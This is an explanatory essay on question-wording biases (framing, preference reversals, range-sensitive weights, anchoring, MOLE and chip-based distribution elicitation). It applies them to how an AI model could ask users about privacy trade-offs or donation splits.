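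Another possible cause is what the options leave out. The standard version mentions either the 200 people who are saved or the 400 who die, but not both. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults four such problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, people chose the gamble 24 per cent of the time in the positive version and 48 per cent in the negative one. When the descriptions of both options included the good and bad outcomes, the figures were 25 and 35 per cent. Complete descriptions removed more than half of the gap, whereas earlier studies, most of them much smaller, had typically found that they removed all of it.

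DeKay's best explanation for the remainder is that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved", so even complete descriptions are slightly lopsided. This fits the data well, though DeKay did not preregister that version of the model. The results on partial descriptions are more useful to a question writer. DeKay raised the share of choices for the gamble from 11 to 62 per cent by varying which outcomes the options mentioned, without changing "saved" to "die". A calendar question that describes the data the company will collect but omits the typing it will save can sway answers in the same way.

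The logistic response model has no term for wording, so the assistant's inference goes wrong whether or not the user is being rational. Suppose the user from the earlier example has a 30 per cent chance of being guarded, and the wording makes privacy look 1 unit better to everyone. (The Many Labs effect is about 1.1 units on this scale.) Guarded users now answer "private" 95 per cent of the time instead of 88, and easygoing users 27 per cent instead of 12. An answer of "private" should raise the probability that the user is guarded to 60 per cent, but an assistant that ignores the wording will raise it to 76. Correcting for this requires estimating the shift from answers to more than one wording.

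### Choosing, pricing, rating and matching

Even after describing the options neutrally, the questioner must choose what kind of answer to ask for. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets with similar average winnings. In a typical pair, one bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the other offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. People often chose the safe bet over the long shot, but then put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

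In a preference reversal, people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. Carelessness cannot explain this, because careless people would make the opposite reversal about as often, and that was much rarer. The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the result with real payments and tighter controls, but reproduced it. The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. In a response model, lowering β makes answers noisier, but it cannot make one form of answer consistently favour the long shot.

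Ratings have their own version of the problem. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked what people would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered more for the intact book ($24 against $20), since few people know how many entries a music dictionary ought to have. People who saw both offered more for the longer one ($27 against $19). Asking a user to rate location sharing on its own could therefore favour whatever is easiest to judge without a comparison, and a torn cover is easier to judge than a 90-day retention period. (Developers who train models on ratings have the separate problem that annotators contradict themselves.)

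In matching, the person adjusts one option until it is as good as another. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) described two road safety programmes for Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. One would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds of people chose the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same table with one figure missing, such as the $55 million, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who writes $40 million thinks that the more effective programme is not worth $55 million. Only about 4 per cent of the matching answers implied a preference for saving more lives.

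The more expensive programme costs an extra $43 million and saves 70 more lives, or about $614,000 per extra life saved. Most people's choices implied that a life was worth more than this, but nearly everyone's matching answers implied that it was worth less. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic called this the prominence effect, in which the attribute people regard as most important has more weight in choice than in matching. They argued that choosing encourages people to look for a good reason, such as "it saves more lives", whereas matching forces them to trade one quantity against another.

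The same may well happen with privacy as with lives. A user could choose the private setting on principle, then say five minutes a week when asked how much typing would make the two settings equally good. Systems that learn only from choices, as most RLHF systems do, would then give privacy more weight than systems that ask about trade-offs. Nobody can say which weight is correct. Choice is defensible because the assistant will eventually have to choose a setting, and matching is defensible because it makes the user consider how much typing they would accept for privacy.

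### Weights need ranges

A designer might try to avoid these difficulties by asking directly how important privacy is compared with convenience. Decision analysts regard this as a mistake. In the standard model, an option's value is a sum over its attributes:

value = (weight of privacy × privacy score) + (weight of typing × typing score) + ...

Each score runs from 0 for the worst outcome under consideration to 1 for the best. A weight is therefore the value of moving from the worst outcome to the best, and it has to change when those outcomes change. If the most typing anyone might have to do rises from 20 to 60 minutes a week, the weight on typing should triple, assuming every minute is equally tedious. A user who says privacy is "twice as important as convenience" has not said how large a change in either they have in mind.

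Swing weighting fixes this by stating the ranges. The assistant describes an imaginary setting in which every attribute is at its worst, and asks which one the user would most like to move from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points, and the user rates the others against it. If another swing is worth more than the first, as in the second column below, it scores above 100. The points are then rescaled into weights.

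| Swing from worst to best | Points if 20 minutes are at stake | Points if 60 minutes are at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Location stored by the company → never leaves the phone | 100 | 100 |
| Typing in bookings every week → no typing | 40 | 120 |
| No travel alerts → automatic alerts | 20 | 20 |

Keeping the data on the phone earns this user 100 points in both cases. Sharing it earns 60 points when it saves 20 minutes of typing and 140 when it saves 60, so the best setting changes even though the user's values have not. Ward Edwards, a founder of behavioural decision research, had left the ranges out of a popular weighting method he devised. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, acknowledged the error and added swings to correct it.

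People still adjust their weights to the range less than they should. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that swing weights responded to the range more than plain importance ratings did, and explicit trade-offs responded most. An assistant using swing weighting also has to ask the user to imagine a calendar worse than any on the market and then do mental arithmetic.

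### Insensitivity to quantity

People may not use an amount even when the question states it. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked what households would pay to prevent migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. Groups told that the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on the feeling this evokes, which the number of birds changes very little.

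Defenders of such surveys blame that particular study. Its participants also read that the birds made up "much less than 1 per cent", "less than 1 per cent" or "about 2 per cent" of the population, three figures that are easy to treat as the same. Richard Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, argues that most well-run surveys do find that people will pay more for a larger benefit. Jerry Hausman replied in the same year that an increase is not enough, because the amount people will pay for two benefits together should match what they will pay for one, plus what they will pay for the other once they have the first. Both sides had ties to the litigation over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which gave rise to the argument. Exxon had funded the bird study, and Carson had worked on an estimate of the damage for the State of Alaska.

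The calendar assistant can run a similar test, asking some users about storing their location for 30 days and others about 300. If the answers match, the users may have ignored the number. But they may instead object to storing the data at all, in which case the matching answers accurately reflect their values. Asking one user about both periods makes the difference hard to miss, but it also hints that the difference should matter.

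### A survey about AI that varied the question

Before the release of ChatGPT, researchers polled 1,000 Americans about who or what should determine the instructions for a powerful AI. They described a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker. They asked either how such a system should be designed or how much people would trust one designed in a given way. Letting the company decide did badly in both versions of the question, and worse in the one about trust. Letting the users' values decide did well except when the AI was advising on government policy. Having the AI consider many possible outcomes and take the action it believed would be best for society was the option that did well throughout.

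Encouragingly, that result held when the question changed. But a question about "should" and one about "trust" differ in meaning as well as wording, and the options were hardly neutral. One promised the "best societal outcome", and another gave the company "whatever" it wanted. A fairer test would also vary those descriptions, for example by mentioning what could happen if the AI were wrong about what is best. The researchers' preparation is still worth copying. In each of four trial runs, participants gave examples of what the AI could do that showed they had misunderstood the description, and the researchers rewrote it each time before the full survey.

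### Design choices and a rewritten question

The evidence favours describing both sides of each option in one question over asking the question twice in opposite frames. Complete descriptions cut the framing effect in DeKay's study by more than half. McDonald and colleagues still found a clear effect in experiments where each person saw both frames. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, answers to the second version moved towards an even split, which suggests that the first answer influenced the second. However, complete descriptions are longer, and some users will skim them.

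Randomising the wording between users lets a developer measure how much the wording affects answers. Reliably detecting a shift from 45 to 55 per cent takes about 400 people per version, which is easy for a popular assistant but too many for a small pilot. Randomising doesn't help the individual user, who still sees one wording and gives one answer. The order of the options is a good thing to randomise, because neither order is more natural and changing it takes users no extra time.

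Asking for two forms of answer helps the assistant understand an individual user but doubles the number of questions, so it is best kept for decisions that are important or hard to undo. When the answers disagree, averaging them would hide the most useful thing the assistant has learned, which is that this user's trade-off depends on how the question is asked.

Here is a bad version of the privacy question, to be answered on a scale from 1 to 10:

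> How important is it to you to stop companies tracking everywhere you go?

It presents one side of the decision in alarming words and leaves out what the user would give up. It also asks for importance without a range, so a 9 could mean that privacy is worth five minutes of typing a week or five hours. A better version would be:

> Your calendar can fill itself in, or you can fill it in yourself. If it fills itself in, the company reads your booking emails and stores your location for 90 days. You do no typing and get alerts telling you when to leave. If you fill it in yourself, the company gets neither your emails nor your location. You type for about 20 minutes a week and get no alerts. Which would you prefer, or are they about equal?

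The assistant picks at random which option comes first. If the decision warrants a second question, it asks how many minutes of typing a week would make the two options equally good.

A user might choose to fill in the calendar and then answer "8 minutes". The choice implies that privacy is worth at least 20 minutes of typing, after allowing for the lost alerts, but the match implies that it is worth only 8. This disagreement matters only if the user's real workload falls between those figures. Below 8 minutes, both answers favour privacy. Above 20, the match favours sharing and the choice doesn't show which option the user would prefer. Between 8 and 20, the assistant should probably start with the private setting because it is easier to reverse.

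The rewritten question takes several times as long to read as the original. The description specifies 20 minutes to make the choice concrete, but a user who has just read that number may use it as a starting point when naming another.

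## Keeping suggested numbers and guesses from steering the answer

The 20 minutes in the rewritten calendar question will probably act as an anchor, pulling the next number the user names towards it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated this effect by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who got a 10 and 45 among people who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

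People also anchor on numbers they have worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. Five seconds is enough for only the first few multiplications, which give a larger result in the descending version. Both groups seem to have started from their partial result and adjusted upward far too little, since the correct answer is 40,320.

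### Why a number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust, but not far enough. Suppose the calendar user would find anything from 10 to 30 minutes reasonable. They would stop at 30 if they started from 60, and at 10 if they started from 5. This account is in some doubt, because *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor.

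The anchor may instead affect what people remember. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, give the example of someone who is asked whether Mount Everest is higher than 5,000 metres and begins by thinking of other mountains of about that height. Similarly, a question about 60 minutes of typing could remind the calendar user of a week full of conferences, and a question about 5 minutes could remind them of a quiet week.

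Another possible explanation is that people take the number as a hint, assuming the assistant would not mention 60 minutes without a reason. That cannot explain the wheel-of-fortune result, but it probably explains part of the effect elsewhere. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found a large average effect of about 0.83 (on a scale close to Cohen's d), which stayed large after corrections for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, when it measured something other than what the question asked about, or when people merely happened to see it. None of these conditions applies to an assistant's opening guess, because it is in the right units, it looks informed, and the user has to decide whether it is correct. None of the experiments described here had an AI supply the number, but there is little reason to expect an AI's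 guess to influence people less than a number from a wheel of fortune.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

All of that concerns questions of fact. In the best-known study of anchoring on values, *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. The sales were real, and a random device chose which answer would count. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

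Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the price levels were arbitrary but consistent with one another. They suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Someone whose range for the ordinary wine is $5 to $30 might say yes or no when asked to pay $25. If they say yes, that implies the better wine is worth more than $25 to them, and they keep their later answers consistent with the first.

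This is a problem for an assistant that learns values by asking, because a user who starts from an inflated figure for location data may then give inflated but orderly figures for emails and contacts, and the assistant will see a consistent set of preferences. The anchor did not change the order of the products, so a designer can trust a user's ranking more than any number of minutes. But the assistant cannot learn from the ranking alone whether privacy is worth 20 minutes of typing to the user.

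Most of the paper's other experiments used an unpleasant noise because it has no market price. In one, 132 people heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream over headphones. Some then had to consider being paid 10 cents to hear it again, some considered 50 cents, and some saw no price. They all then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear 10, 30 or 60 seconds more. The average was 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents, 60 cents for those who had considered 50, and 44 cents for those who had seen no price.

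Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated this experiment with 116 students in Bologna and got averages of 20, 25 and 23 cents. Prices averaged 29 per cent higher with the high anchor than with the low one, compared with 50 per cent in the original, and this gap between the anchors was not statistically significant. Like the original study, they capped a few very high prices at 101 cents, and without the cap the gap disappeared. They could not compare the two studies in detail because the original experiment's data are lost.

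Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the replication by Maniadis and colleagues was too imprecise to count as a failure. Nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them, and the results were compatible with anything from no effect to a sizeable one. Simonsohn also repeats the social security experiment in class every year, and a recent class showed the effect with tickets to see Jerry Seinfeld. They are right about the statistics, and Maniadis and colleagues did not regard their one small experiment as conclusive.

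Later work has not restored the original confidence in anchoring effects. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), a meta-analysis of 53 studies of buying and selling prices, describes strong early results followed by weaker and less consistent ones. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) contrasts the varied results for preferences with the robust effect on classic factual questions. Still, *Anchoring in Payment* found anchoring with real money in field studies of "pay what you want" sales covering 21,997 people, where low anchors had more influence than high ones. It seems safe to assume that anchors can move stated values, but not to assume how much.

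Survey researchers met this problem when they tried to put prices on public goods such as clean rivers. Their surveys often ask first whether a household would pay a given amount, such as $50, and then ask for the most it would pay. Ariely and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s in which a higher opening figure led to higher final answers, an effect called starting-point bias. An adaptive assistant is especially vulnerable to this bias because it would naturally open with its own best estimate. If the user's answer then moves towards that estimate, the assistant will treat the agreement as evidence that the estimate was right.

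### Where an assistant introduces anchors

The most obvious anchor is an opening guess, such as "I'm assuming privacy is worth about 20 minutes a week to you. Is that right?" A slider's starting position can also be an anchor, even if the designer chose it only to make the screen look tidy. An example that explains the format ("for instance, 45 minutes") can be one too, because it is in the same units as the answer, even though it has nothing to do with the user's values.

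A summary of what similar people said is harder to judge because it contains real information. But it doesn't show what the user's own privacy is worth to them, and they may treat it as though it did. In the payment studies, describing the anchor as what other people pay, or ought to pay, did not increase its effect. This suggests that the effect comes mostly from the number itself.

Earlier questions, such as the one that mentions 20 minutes of typing, are the easiest anchors to overlook. Decision analysts' trade-off questions also show people numbers, and *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi‐Attribute Value Theory* (2026) notes that many methods of eliciting weights do not explicitly account for anchoring biases.

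### Measuring the pull

A designer can find out how much an opening guess matters by varying it at random. Suppose half of the users see an opening guess of 20 minutes and the other half see 60, and their average answers are 30 and 46. The anchoring index is the difference between the answers divided by the difference between the anchors:

anchoring index = (46 − 30) / (60 − 20) = 16 / 40 = 0.4

An index of 0 means the guess had no effect, and an index of 1 means answers moved by as much as the guess did. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the index can be estimated to within about 0.2 with 100 users per group, and to within about 0.1 with 400.

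It is tempting to go further and calculate what people would have said without a guess. The simplest way is to assume a linear pull, in which each answer is a weighted average of the anchor and the unanchored answer:

answer = 0.4 × anchor + 0.6 × unanchored answer

For the first group, 30 = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × unanchored answer, so the unanchored answer is 22 / 0.6, or about 36.7 minutes. The second group gives the same figure because the index was calculated to make the two groups agree, so the match doesn't confirm the estimate.

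The model assumes that both groups would have given the same average answer without a guess, which is reasonable if people are assigned at random. It also assumes that people have an unanchored answer to recover, and that every anchor pulls by the same fraction, whether it is high or low, near or far. The payment studies are evidence against a constant fraction. Low anchors pulled more than high ones, and the effect depended less on the distance between two anchors than on how many people's payments fell between them. Guesses of 200 and 240 minutes are also 40 minutes apart, but almost nobody's answer lies between them. The noise experiments allow a rough check of the model because both included a group that saw no anchor.

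| | Anchors | Average answers | Index | Unanchored answer, by the model | Answer with no anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar example | 20 and 60 minutes | 30 and 46 | 0.40 | 36.7 | |
| Original noise experiment | 10 and 50 cents | 39.8 and 59.6 | 0.49 | 69 | 43.9 |
| Bologna replication | 10 and 50 cents | 19.6 and 25.2 | 0.14 | 21.2 | 22.8 |

The model does well for Bologna but badly for the original study, where it puts the unanchored price above both groups' averages, although the actual price was between them. This check is not quite fair because the anchor referred to 30 seconds of noise, while the averages cover three durations. A designer who wants to know the unanchored answer should add a third group that sees no guess.

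The index is still useful for illustrating how a guess makes answers less informative. Under the linear model, if two users would have said 10 and 50 minutes but both see a guess of 30, they will answer 18 and 42. The difference between them shrinks from 40 minutes to 24, so the assistant learns less about how each user differs from others, which was the reason for asking. The assistant could reverse the formula to recover 10 and 50, but that would also magnify any random error in the answers by two-thirds.

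### Warnings, extremes and asking first

The simplest remedy, warning people about anchoring, doesn't work. Welsh and Begg cite earlier research, some of it their own, in which awareness of the effect did not reduce it. They also cite a study by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) in which getting people to consider values other than the anchor helped. This fits the memory-based explanation, since thinking about other values should bring other evidence to mind. But someone has to notice the anchor first, which is harder outside an experiment, for example when the user read the number in an email that morning.

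There is little sign that asking for the lowest and highest reasonable figures before the best guess has the same benefit. In *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, Clausen and Welsh (2018) had 62 people forecast the scores of Australian football teams, after saying whether the team would score more or less than an arbitrary number between 20 and 300. People typed a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate, and their best estimates still rose with the anchor (a correlation of 0.27). The older idea that people anchor on their own best guess, and so give ranges that are too narrow, has mixed support. In Welsh and Begg's first experiment, asking for the best guess before the range made no significant difference.

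Asking before showing the guess needs less evidence to justify it, because a number the user has not seen cannot affect the answer. The assistant can record the answer, then show its guess and let the user revise. It should keep both answers and learn mainly from the first. In the calendar example, the assistant would ask how many minutes would make the two options equally good before mentioning that the real figure is 20. However, the user may then choose a setting to match the number they have just given, as Ariely and colleagues describe. Varying the order between users would at least show which effect is larger.

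### More-Or-Less Elicitation

Welsh and Begg's own remedy is More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE), in which the person never gives a number. A program shows ten pairs of numbers, and the person says which number in each pair is closer to the answer. The idea is that people compare better than they estimate, and that no single number can dominate the answer when there are twenty. MOLE would work as follows for the calendar.

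1. The designer sets a starting range wide enough to include any reasonable answer, say 0 to 120 minutes.
2. The program draws two numbers at random from the range, say 30 and 90. The user picks the closer one and rates their confidence from 50 per cent (guessing) to 100 per cent (certain).
3. If the user picks 30 and is certain, the program removes everything above 60, the midpoint, since any larger number would be closer to 90. The range is now 0 to 60.
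4. The next pair is 10 and 50. The user picks 10 with 70 per cent confidence. The program leaves the range alone and records an estimate 70 per cent of the way from 50 to 10, which is 22.
5. After ten pairs, what remains of the range is everything the user has not ruled out. The program discards the estimates from pairs that lie outside it and averages the rest to get a best guess.

In the first experiment, 31 students judged how many circles were on a screen. About 85 per cent of the MOLE ranges contained the true number, compared with under 30 per cent when students named a minimum and maximum themselves, a typical case of overprecision. *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh, Lee and Begg, 2008) had earlier put the MOLE figure at 91 per cent, with different exclusions. The best guesses from MOLE had a correlation of 0.64 with the true numbers, while those from the direct methods had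 none. The first pair of numbers had no detectable influence on the final guess.

The high success rate is less impressive than it looks. The starting range was 0 to 400 and there were always between 100 and 300 circles, so a student who ruled nothing out would have been right every time. The average MOLE range was 264 wide, more than three times as wide as the direct ones. In a test closer to real use, 158 oil industry staff forecast prices and weather, and MOLE ranges contained the truth at least 17 percentage points more often than direct ones. But on general knowledge questions, the typical error of the best guess was no smaller than with direct questions, and MOLE took 90 seconds per question instead of 39.

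Clausen and Welsh's football study was the first to test MOLE against a planted anchor. With MOLE, the correlation between anchors and estimates fell from 0.27 to 0.02. MOLE's random pairs add noise, which would weaken any correlation, but the estimates' correlation with the actual scores did not fall. So MOLE probably removes most of the anchor's influence. However, its estimates were less accurate, off by 46 points on average compared with 40 for direct estimates.

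The averaging rule is a likely cause. Each estimate lies between the two numbers on the screen, so if the user's true answer is 5 minutes and they are 90 per cent confident that it is closer to 30 than to 50, the program records 32. A user who has no idea and always answers 50 per cent will end up near the middle of the starting range, at 60 minutes if the range is 0 to 120 and at 30 if it is 0 to 60. In the football study the middle was 150 points, far more than a team usually scores. MOLE therefore replaces a psychological anchor with an arithmetical one, which the designer sets. Values have no true score to check the estimates against, so anyone using MOLE for them should try two starting ranges and calculate the anchoring index from the results.

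It is also unclear which part of the method helps. In another experiment, people who estimated the same display ten times, with other displays in between, did about as well as with MOLE. This took them 17 minutes instead of 3, so MOLE may be mainly a faster way to get repeated judgements. Ten comparisons are still too many to ask of someone choosing a calendar setting.

### When a guess is worth showing

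There is a good case for letting the assistant guess. Confirming "about 20 minutes" takes one tap, which is easier than thinking of a figure. Many people have never considered how much typing they would do to avoid sharing their location, and if asked an open question, they may enter a random number or give up. A guess based on similar users would often serve them better.

A guess steers people most when they have little knowledge or experience to draw on. In Clausen and Welsh's study, the less people followed football, the more the anchor affected them (a correlation of −0.46). Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2024), in *It's education, not gender*, found stronger anchoring in wage demands among people with less education and work experience. A user with no figure in mind may adopt the assistant's guess entirely, and the assistant cannot tell this from real agreement.

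Suppose the assistant thinks its guess has a 50 per cent chance of being about right. Suppose also that everyone confirms a correct guess, but 40 per cent of users confirm a wrong one because it is already there and seems reasonable. A confirmation should then raise the assistant's confidence to 71 per cent (0.5 / 0.7). If the assistant assumes that people confirm only correct guesses, it will become certain. A correction is much better evidence because the user made the effort to change the suggested number, though they probably didn't move far enough from it.

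This suggests that the assistant should decide separately what to do and what to conclude about the user. For a setting that is easy to change, such as how early to send an alert, it can show a guess and act on it if the user confirms, while still treating the number as mostly its own guess. The location setting is hard to undo, so the assistant should ask first and show its guess only if the user has tried to answer and could not.

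## Asking for a range or a distribution: intervals, quantiles and chips

A user who says that privacy is worth 8 minutes of typing a week might be sure of that number, or might have picked it from a range of 2 to 20. An assistant can't tell which from the number alone. Expert elicitation has the best-developed methods for measuring this uncertainty.

Suppose an assistant manages someone's donations and needs to know what percentage the donor would like to send abroad. If errors in either direction are equally bad, a best guess is enough. But if sending a percentage point too much is three times as bad as sending one too little, the assistant should choose a lower figure, one with only a 25 per cent chance of being too high. To find that figure, it needs a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible answer.

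### Three ways to ask

*Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (Soares, Sharples and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 health studies. Ten used a fixed-interval method, in which the asker sets ranges of values and the person says how probable each range is. Seven used a variable-interval method, in which the asker sets the probabilities and the person names the values that match them.

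The roulette method, also called chips and bins, is a graphical fixed-interval method. Instead of typing in probabilities, the person spreads a set number of chips over bins that represent the ranges. With 20 chips, each chip stands for 5 per cent, so the total always comes to 100 per cent.

Zondervan-Zwijnenburg, van de Schoot-Hubeek and colleagues (2017), in *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, used a paper version with stickers. Four behavioural scientists estimated how closely intelligence and school performance go together at a special school. With bins added, the same procedure would work like this for the donor:

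1. The donor marks a best guess on a line from 0 to 100 per cent.
2. The donor marks the lowest and highest figures that seem possible. (These can act as anchors, like any other number.)
3. The assistant divides the range between the limits into bins of equal width.
4. The donor places 20 chips, putting more of them where the right figure seems more likely to be.
5. The donor looks at the resulting shape and moves any chips that seem wrong.

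Suppose the limits are 0 and 50, and the chips fall as follows.

| Percentage sent abroad | Chips | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 10–20 | 5 | 25% | 35% |
| 20–30 | 7 | 35% | 70% |
| 30–40 | 4 | 20% | 90% |
| 40–50 | 2 | 10% | 100% |

To get the mean, the assistant multiplies the midpoint of each bin by the number of chips in it, adds up the results and divides by 20:

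mean = (2 × 5 + 5 × 15 + 7 × 25 + 4 × 35 + 2 × 45) / 20 = 490 / 20 = 24.5

To find the quartiles, the assistant counts chips from the left. A quarter of the 20 chips is 5, and the lowest bin holds 2, so the lower quartile is 3 chips into the next bin, which holds 5. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, that is three-fifths of the way from 10 to 20, or 16. The same method gives a median of about 24.3 and an upper quartile of 32.5. Cutting off one chip (5 per cent) at each end leaves a 90 per cent range of 5 to 45. For the donor who minds overshooting three times as much as undershooting, the assistant should therefore send the lower quartile, 16 per cent, abroad.

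Other methods can produce the same distribution from different questions. In one hybrid method, the person names the lowest, highest and most likely values, software builds four ranges from them, and the person gives a probability for each range.

| Method | What the assistant asks | Answers that match the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals, in numbers | How probable is it that your figure is between 0 and 10 per cent? Between 10 and 20? (And so on.) | 10, 25, 35, 20 and 10 per cent |
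| Variable intervals, by bisection | What figure is yours equally likely to be above or below? If yours is below that, what figure splits the lower part equally? And the upper part? | 24.3, then 16 and 32.5 |
| Variable intervals, as a range | What figure is there only a 5 per cent chance that yours is below? And above? | 5 and 45 |
| Hybrid | What are the lowest, highest and most likely figures? How probable is each of these four ranges? | 0, 50 and 25, then 16, 36, 33 and 15 per cent |

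The distribution that people's answers imply depends on which of these methods the assistant uses. If a donor had a perfectly clear distribution in mind, the assistant would draw much the same curve whichever question it asked.

### Drawing a distribution or stating numbers

The best evidence for drawing comes from *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (Goldstein and Rothschild, 2014), which tested 619 adults online. Each person watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 flash past in a minute, then predicted another 100 numbers from the same source. Some people built the whole predicted sample on screen by clicking 100 virtual balls into ten bins. Others stated features of it in numbers. For example, one group imagined the balls lined up from smallest to largest and gave the values of seven of them, including the 11th, the 50th and the 90th. The researchers knew which numbers each person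 had seen, so they could calculate the right answers.

For those seven values, the drawn answers were off by 0.94 on average and the stated ones by 2.09. Drawing helped even with the mean, where errors were 70 per cent larger when people stated it directly than when it was calculated from drawings. Drawing also made answers less sensitive to the order of the numbers, which should not have mattered. Each set appeared in one of two orders, and changing the order moved the average stated answer by 1.2 but the average drawn one by only 0.4.

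When people stated their values, about 60 per cent gave at least one ball a lower value than the ball before it, which is impossible if the balls are in order of size. Even without these people, errors were 26 per cent larger for stated answers than for drawn ones.

However, this was a favourable test for drawing. There were only ten possible values, each with its own bin, so nobody had to decide where the bins should begin and end. The participants were also describing variation they had just watched, whereas a donor placing chips may be describing doubt about a single figure.

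*Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that comes closer to that. It used the simulated medical problem described earlier, in which 72 students chose between two pills each day and saw how many patients recovered. The students then estimated a single unknown number, the proportion of all patients who would recover on the better pill. Each student gave four distributions, two with chips and two by bisection.

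Bisection and chips did equally well at locating the centre, and neither was systematically too high or too low. Both did badly on the spread. Students' distributions were typically about four times as wide as the evidence justified when they had seen plenty of consistent evidence, but about half as wide as they should have been when the evidence was sparse and erratic. Bisection tended to give wider distributions than chips when the evidence was plentiful and consistent, and otherwise the methods were similar. A donor's chips may therefore be a better guide to the donor's preferred figure than to how sure the donor is of it.

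Abbas and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, compared fixed values with fixed probabilities, which they presented on a probability wheel (a disc with a coloured sector whose size represents the probability). Fixed values were slightly but consistently more accurate, slightly faster, and produced fewer answers in an impossible order. Most participants preferred them. Bojke and colleagues cite a later study by Ferretti and colleagues in which fixed values made little difference to performance.

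Chips have a clearer advantage in ease of use, at least among students. In Bojke's experiment, 43 per cent found chips easy and 24 per cent found bisection easy, and about two-thirds said they would choose chips in future. Doctors were less keen on chips in a small study by Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, which compared chips with the hybrid method. They invited 27 cancer and urology specialists and interviewed seven. One gave up on the chips, protesting that "It can't be done with 20 crosses!" The six who gave complete answers found chips slightly easier, but thought the hybrid represented their beliefs slightly better. Five of the seven would choose the hybrid another time, and one said that it made them think more.

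The doctors' combined distribution was narrower with chips, and its mean was 10 per cent instead of 14. Nobody knew the correct figure, so the study cannot show which method got closer to it. It also provides no evidence for variable intervals, because the hybrid is also a fixed-interval method, though its ranges depend on the person's own limits.

*Experimental Investigation on the Elicitation of Subjective Distributions* (Barrera-Causil, Correa and Marmolejo-Ramos, 2019) reports a result that seems to contradict Goldstein and Rothschild's. In the experiment, 33 students estimated how often a number had appeared in a sequence. Those who answered questions about bets gave less scattered estimates than those who drew a distribution, although the two groups' averages were similar. But the students who drew used a grid whose vertical scale ran from "absolutely impossible" to "absolutely certain",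 and nothing made their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. A fixed supply of chips does make them add up, so the result is weak evidence against chips.

The results probably differ mostly because the tasks differed. Drawing has a large advantage when people reproduce a spread they have seen, but little or none when they express doubt about one number. In Bojke's experiment, both methods also began with training and a question about limits, which may have helped bisection. Chips are still a reasonable default for ordinary users because more people find them easy.

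People using chips may also be easier to influence than people using bisection. In a follow-up, Bojke and colleagues showed students a distribution that supposedly came from a group. Of those using chips, 57 per cent changed their answers, compared with 32 per cent of those using bisection. This is another reason to collect a donor's answer before showing what similar donors said.

### How the bins shift the answer

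The choice of bins affects the result. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal share for each range offered. They call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the asker divides up the possibilities. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know.

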